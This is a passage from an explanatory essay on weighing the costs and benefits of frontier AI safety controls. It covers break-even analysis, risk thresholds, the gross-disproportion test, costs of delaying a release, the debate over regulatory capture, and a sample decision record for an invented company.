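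Sunstein suggests several ways to proceed when the numbers are this poor. Analysts can look for an upper or lower bound, or compare the benefit with something that already has a price, such as a statistical life. If neither is possible, they should state the conditions under which the benefit would justify the cost, which Sunstein calls "conditional justification". In the example, the month of testing is justified if it removes at least 0.2 points, so the safety staff and an outside reviewer can argue about one number. *Uneasy Case for Breakeven Analysis*, a reply to Sunstein, observes that his enthusiasm for this break-even method goes beyond official policy, although the White House budget office strongly recommends reporting break-even values. One good reason for caution is that the method settles little when honest guesses fall on both sides of the threshold, as they would if plausible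 estimates for the month ran from 0.02 to 0.4 points. It works much better for the filter, which is worth its cost to society even if the estimate of its effect is thirty times too high.

Very large losses cause the opposite problem. If the harm were human extinction and someone valued it at $1,000 trillion, the whole package would break even if it lowered the risk by about two in a million. No test could detect so small a reduction, so nearly any control would pass, even a useless one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that even a negligible chance of such a disaster makes the severity look infinite.

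Economists have tried to estimate how much society should spend on preventing the worst outcomes. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from everyday safety choices, which imply that a person would pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of dying. In most of the cases Jones considers, this justifies spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing AI risk, even if future generations count for nothing. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a government acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, even if the probability of disaster were about 1%. That result assumes the spending guarantees safety, which no real control does.

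Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, think standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes, without relying on the interests of people who haven't been born. Some philosophers, called longtermists, argue that preventing catastrophe matters above all because so many people could live in the future. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now, so democratic governments can't base policy on it. These arguments support a larger total budget, but a company still has to find out which controls are worth funding.

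The cost of a delay includes the benefits of AI that it postpones, which can be very large. Customers lose little when one company waits, because they can use a rival's model, but nobody gets the newer model if every company waits. *The Economics of p(doom)* assumes that advanced AI could raise economic growth to 30% a year. If growth would otherwise be 3%, starting that boom a month later would leave the economy about 2% smaller at every later date, or about $2 trillion a year for a world economy of a little over $100 trillion. On that assumption, a month's delay would have to reduce the risk a great deal to be worthwhile, unless the harm at stake is also far more than $1 trillion. Waiting can also be dangerous. Gan cites a 2026 model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner in which faster development lowers the total risk when staying at the current level of technology isn't safe.

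Ziosi and colleagues conclude that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety decisions with this much uncertainty. One alternative they mention, robust decision making, comes from climate and disaster planning. Analysts test each option against many plausible futures and prefer one that does reasonably well in most of them. It has rarely been tried on frontier AI.

### A fixed limit on risk

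A regulator can also set a limit on risk and require whatever controls bring a product below it. In American aviation, a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. With a limit of 0.2% a year, the invented company would need both the filter and the month of testing, because the filter alone leaves the risk at 0.25%.

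Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that setting a risk limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. An absolute limit also guards against what Ziosi and colleagues call the "boiling frog" problem. If each company only checks that its new model adds little risk compared with its rivals' latest models, every step can look small while total risk keeps rising.

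However, a limit doesn't depend on the cost of controls, so it can be too weak as well as too strict. A company at 0.19% would not have to act under the 0.2% limit, even if a $1 million control could halve the risk and save society an expected $950 million. A limit also depends on the same unreliable estimates as break-even analysis, and Koessler and colleagues warn that it rewards companies for artificially low ones. A company at 0.25% needs only slightly more optimistic assumptions to pass. The EU's Code of Practice calls for a safety margin to allow for such errors, but Ziosi and colleagues report that companies often leave it out.

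Nobody has yet agreed on numerical limits for AI risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observes that companies mostly describe help with biological weapons in phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which are too vague to enforce consistently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tried to turn companies' wording into common numerical limits but found too little evidence to do so for biological risk. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major jurisdiction has decided what failure rate is acceptable for high-risk AI, and engineers shouldn't make that decision for the public. Koessler and colleagues also think regulators are the most legitimate people to set limits, but for now recommend using risk limits mainly to help choose capability thresholds, the abilities at which a model needs stronger safeguards, because testers can measure abilities more reliably than risk.

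### Reducing risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate

British safety law starts from a presumption in favour of the control. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the courts held that an employer may refuse a practicable safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Engineers call this reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, has no formula for "grossly". Some of its inspectors use rules of thumb, under which a measure is still required if it costs up to three times its benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones.

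In an example from HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, a chemical plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Preventing it is worth about £9,300 over the plant's 25 years. If that value is multiplied by ten, the company might have to spend up to about £93,000.

The checklist also has sensible rules about what a company may count, and AI companies could use most of them. A company may count only the cost of what the measure needs, and it has to subtract any savings. It may count lost production but not production it merely postpones, such as oil that stays in the ground while engineers repair a platform. AI models differ from oil because they soon become obsolete. If a control delays a model by a month and its successor still arrives on the original date, the company loses a month of sales for good, but if the successor is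 delayed too, much of the income is only late. A company that relies heavily on lost production also has to show that it couldn't do the work during planned downtime. An AI company would have to show that it couldn't run the extra tests during its normal release preparations.

HSE weighs the company's own costs against the benefits to everyone. In the AI example, the month of testing costs the company $1.6 billion and avoids $1.5 billion in harm. The ratio of cost to benefit is about 1.1, well short of gross disproportion, so the company would have to wait.

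| Rule | Filter | Month of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Company's break-even | Adopt | Reject |
| Society's break-even | Adopt | Reject, narrowly |
| Limit of 0.2% a year | Required | Required |
| Gross disproportion | Required | Required |

The presumption suits AI in one respect, because it puts the burden of proof on the company, which holds most of the evidence. But HSE expects companies to start from established good practice, and frontier AI has little of it. The test also leaves out customers' losses, so it can require a delay that does the public more harm than good. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* suggests that the test eases the problem of infinite severity. It probably does so only in practice, where inspectors use judgement, because if the test is applied literally, no cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite loss.

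### Who makes the estimates

Companies have reasons to estimate costs high and risks low, and advocates have reasons to do the opposite. Wilson's comparison of testing fees with training budgets made testing look almost free because it left out delay. Mueller's €31 billion estimate for the AI Act treated every system as high-risk. Both showed enough of their work for other people to find the problem, which is more useful than giving a neutral-sounding figure without a method.

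A company can reduce the effect of these interests by having different people estimate the cost and the benefit, and by asking an outsider to check both. It should also get the estimates before managers announce what they want to do. The outsider should check the finance department's $1.6 billion as carefully as the safety staff's 0.15. The $1.6 billion depends on κ, Gan's measure of how much speed matters, and it falls to about $200 million if κ is smaller.

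### The charge of regulatory capture

Large companies sometimes gain from expensive rules. In a Fortune newsletter, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) reports Sacks's accusation that Anthropic uses fear of AI to get strict regulation that only it can easily comply with, which would eliminate start-ups and open models as competitors. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry's leading companies shape its rules to protect themselves.

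The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) argues that only rich companies could afford independent testing and that a ten-person start-up couldn't staff a complex compliance programme. It adds that limits on open models would push their users towards companies like Anthropic. The article compares this with drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that no cheap copies of their medicines could reach the market.

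Amodei replied in August 2026 that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies whose revenue or training spending is below a set level, or apply only to the most advanced models. Kahn is also unpersuaded by the accusation. Large restaurant chains find food safety rules easier to follow than small cafés do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the rules.

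Exemptions like these answer the objection about the ten-person start-up fairly well. They don't answer the objection about open models, since a large company that gives its model away could still have to pass a test designed for models that stay on their developers' servers. There may be good safety reasons to test open models strictly, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The rule would still help Anthropic, but Anthropic's motives don't determine whether the rule is worthwhile.

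The calculation should include the costs of regulatory capture. If a rule drove out small competitors and the remaining large companies charged $1 billion a year more, most of that would be a transfer to them from their customers. The transfer would largely cancel out in the total costs and benefits to society, but a government would have good reason to object to it. Any products that disappeared would be an additional loss. Anyone assessing a proposal from a large company should therefore work out what the rule would cost a small rival as well as the company proposing it.

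### A record of the decision

Ziosi and colleagues note that risk management standards require companies to record and review their assessments, and that the EU's code asks developers to explain why they went ahead with a release. The record for a single control can fit on a page. The invented company might fill it in as follows.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release on 1 March with the new filter, without the extra month of testing |
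| Baseline | Release on 1 March with last year's filter |
| Cost to the company | Filter $100 million (range $80–150 million), month $1.6 billion (range $0.2–10 billion) |
| Cost to others | $2 billion to customers if the release waits (range $0.5–4 billion) |
| Harm at stake | $1 trillion, a tenth of it borne by the company |
| Break-even for the company | Filter 0.1 points, month 1.6 points |
| Break-even for society | Filter 0.01 points, month 0.2 points |
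| Estimated effect | Filter 0.35 points (range 0.05–0.5), month 0.15 points (range 0.02–0.4) |
| Who estimated | Finance (costs), safety staff (effects), outside reviewer (both) |
| Disagreement | The reviewer thinks the month would remove 0.25 points |
| What would change the decision | Rivals agree to the same month, or tests find a serious weakness |
| Dates for checking | 1 September, and 1 March next year |

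The disagreement is the most useful entry in the record. If the reviewer is right, the month's delay is worth $2.5 billion to society and costs customers $2 billion, so it would be worthwhile for society but still not for the company. A board could decide to wait anyway, or a regulator could make every company wait. Anthropic already gives its risk reports to its board and trustees, and it could include records like this one.

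Some faults in such a record suggest that the weighing was unfair:

- The costs have exact figures, while the record dismisses the harm as impossible to quantify.
- The company counts staff and tests it would have paid for anyway.
- The company counts only the harm it would have to pay for, or presents its lost market share as a loss to the country.
- An advocate assumes that the control prevents the whole disaster, or leaves out the users it blocks.
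- Somebody rejected or approved a package without weighing its parts.
- The assumptions changed after the answer came out, and nobody wrote down why.

When the company makes the decision, it should set a date for checking the results, before it knows whether they will be embarrassing. In September the finance staff can compare the filter's actual running cost with the $100 million. They can't observe the loss from a delay that never happened, but they can look at what customers did when a rival's new model came out a month before the company's. The safety staff can list the serious weaknesses that outsiders found after release and judge how many the extra month of testing would have caught. The check a year after release matters because first-year costs can be misleading, as they were for Sarbanes-Oxley.

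Someone who didn't make the original estimates should do the comparison, and the company should keep the old figures next to the new ones. If being a month behind a rival turns out to cost $300 million instead of $1.6 billion, the finance department should use the lower figure for the next model. If outsiders find nothing that another month would have caught, the safety staff should lower their estimate of 0.15.
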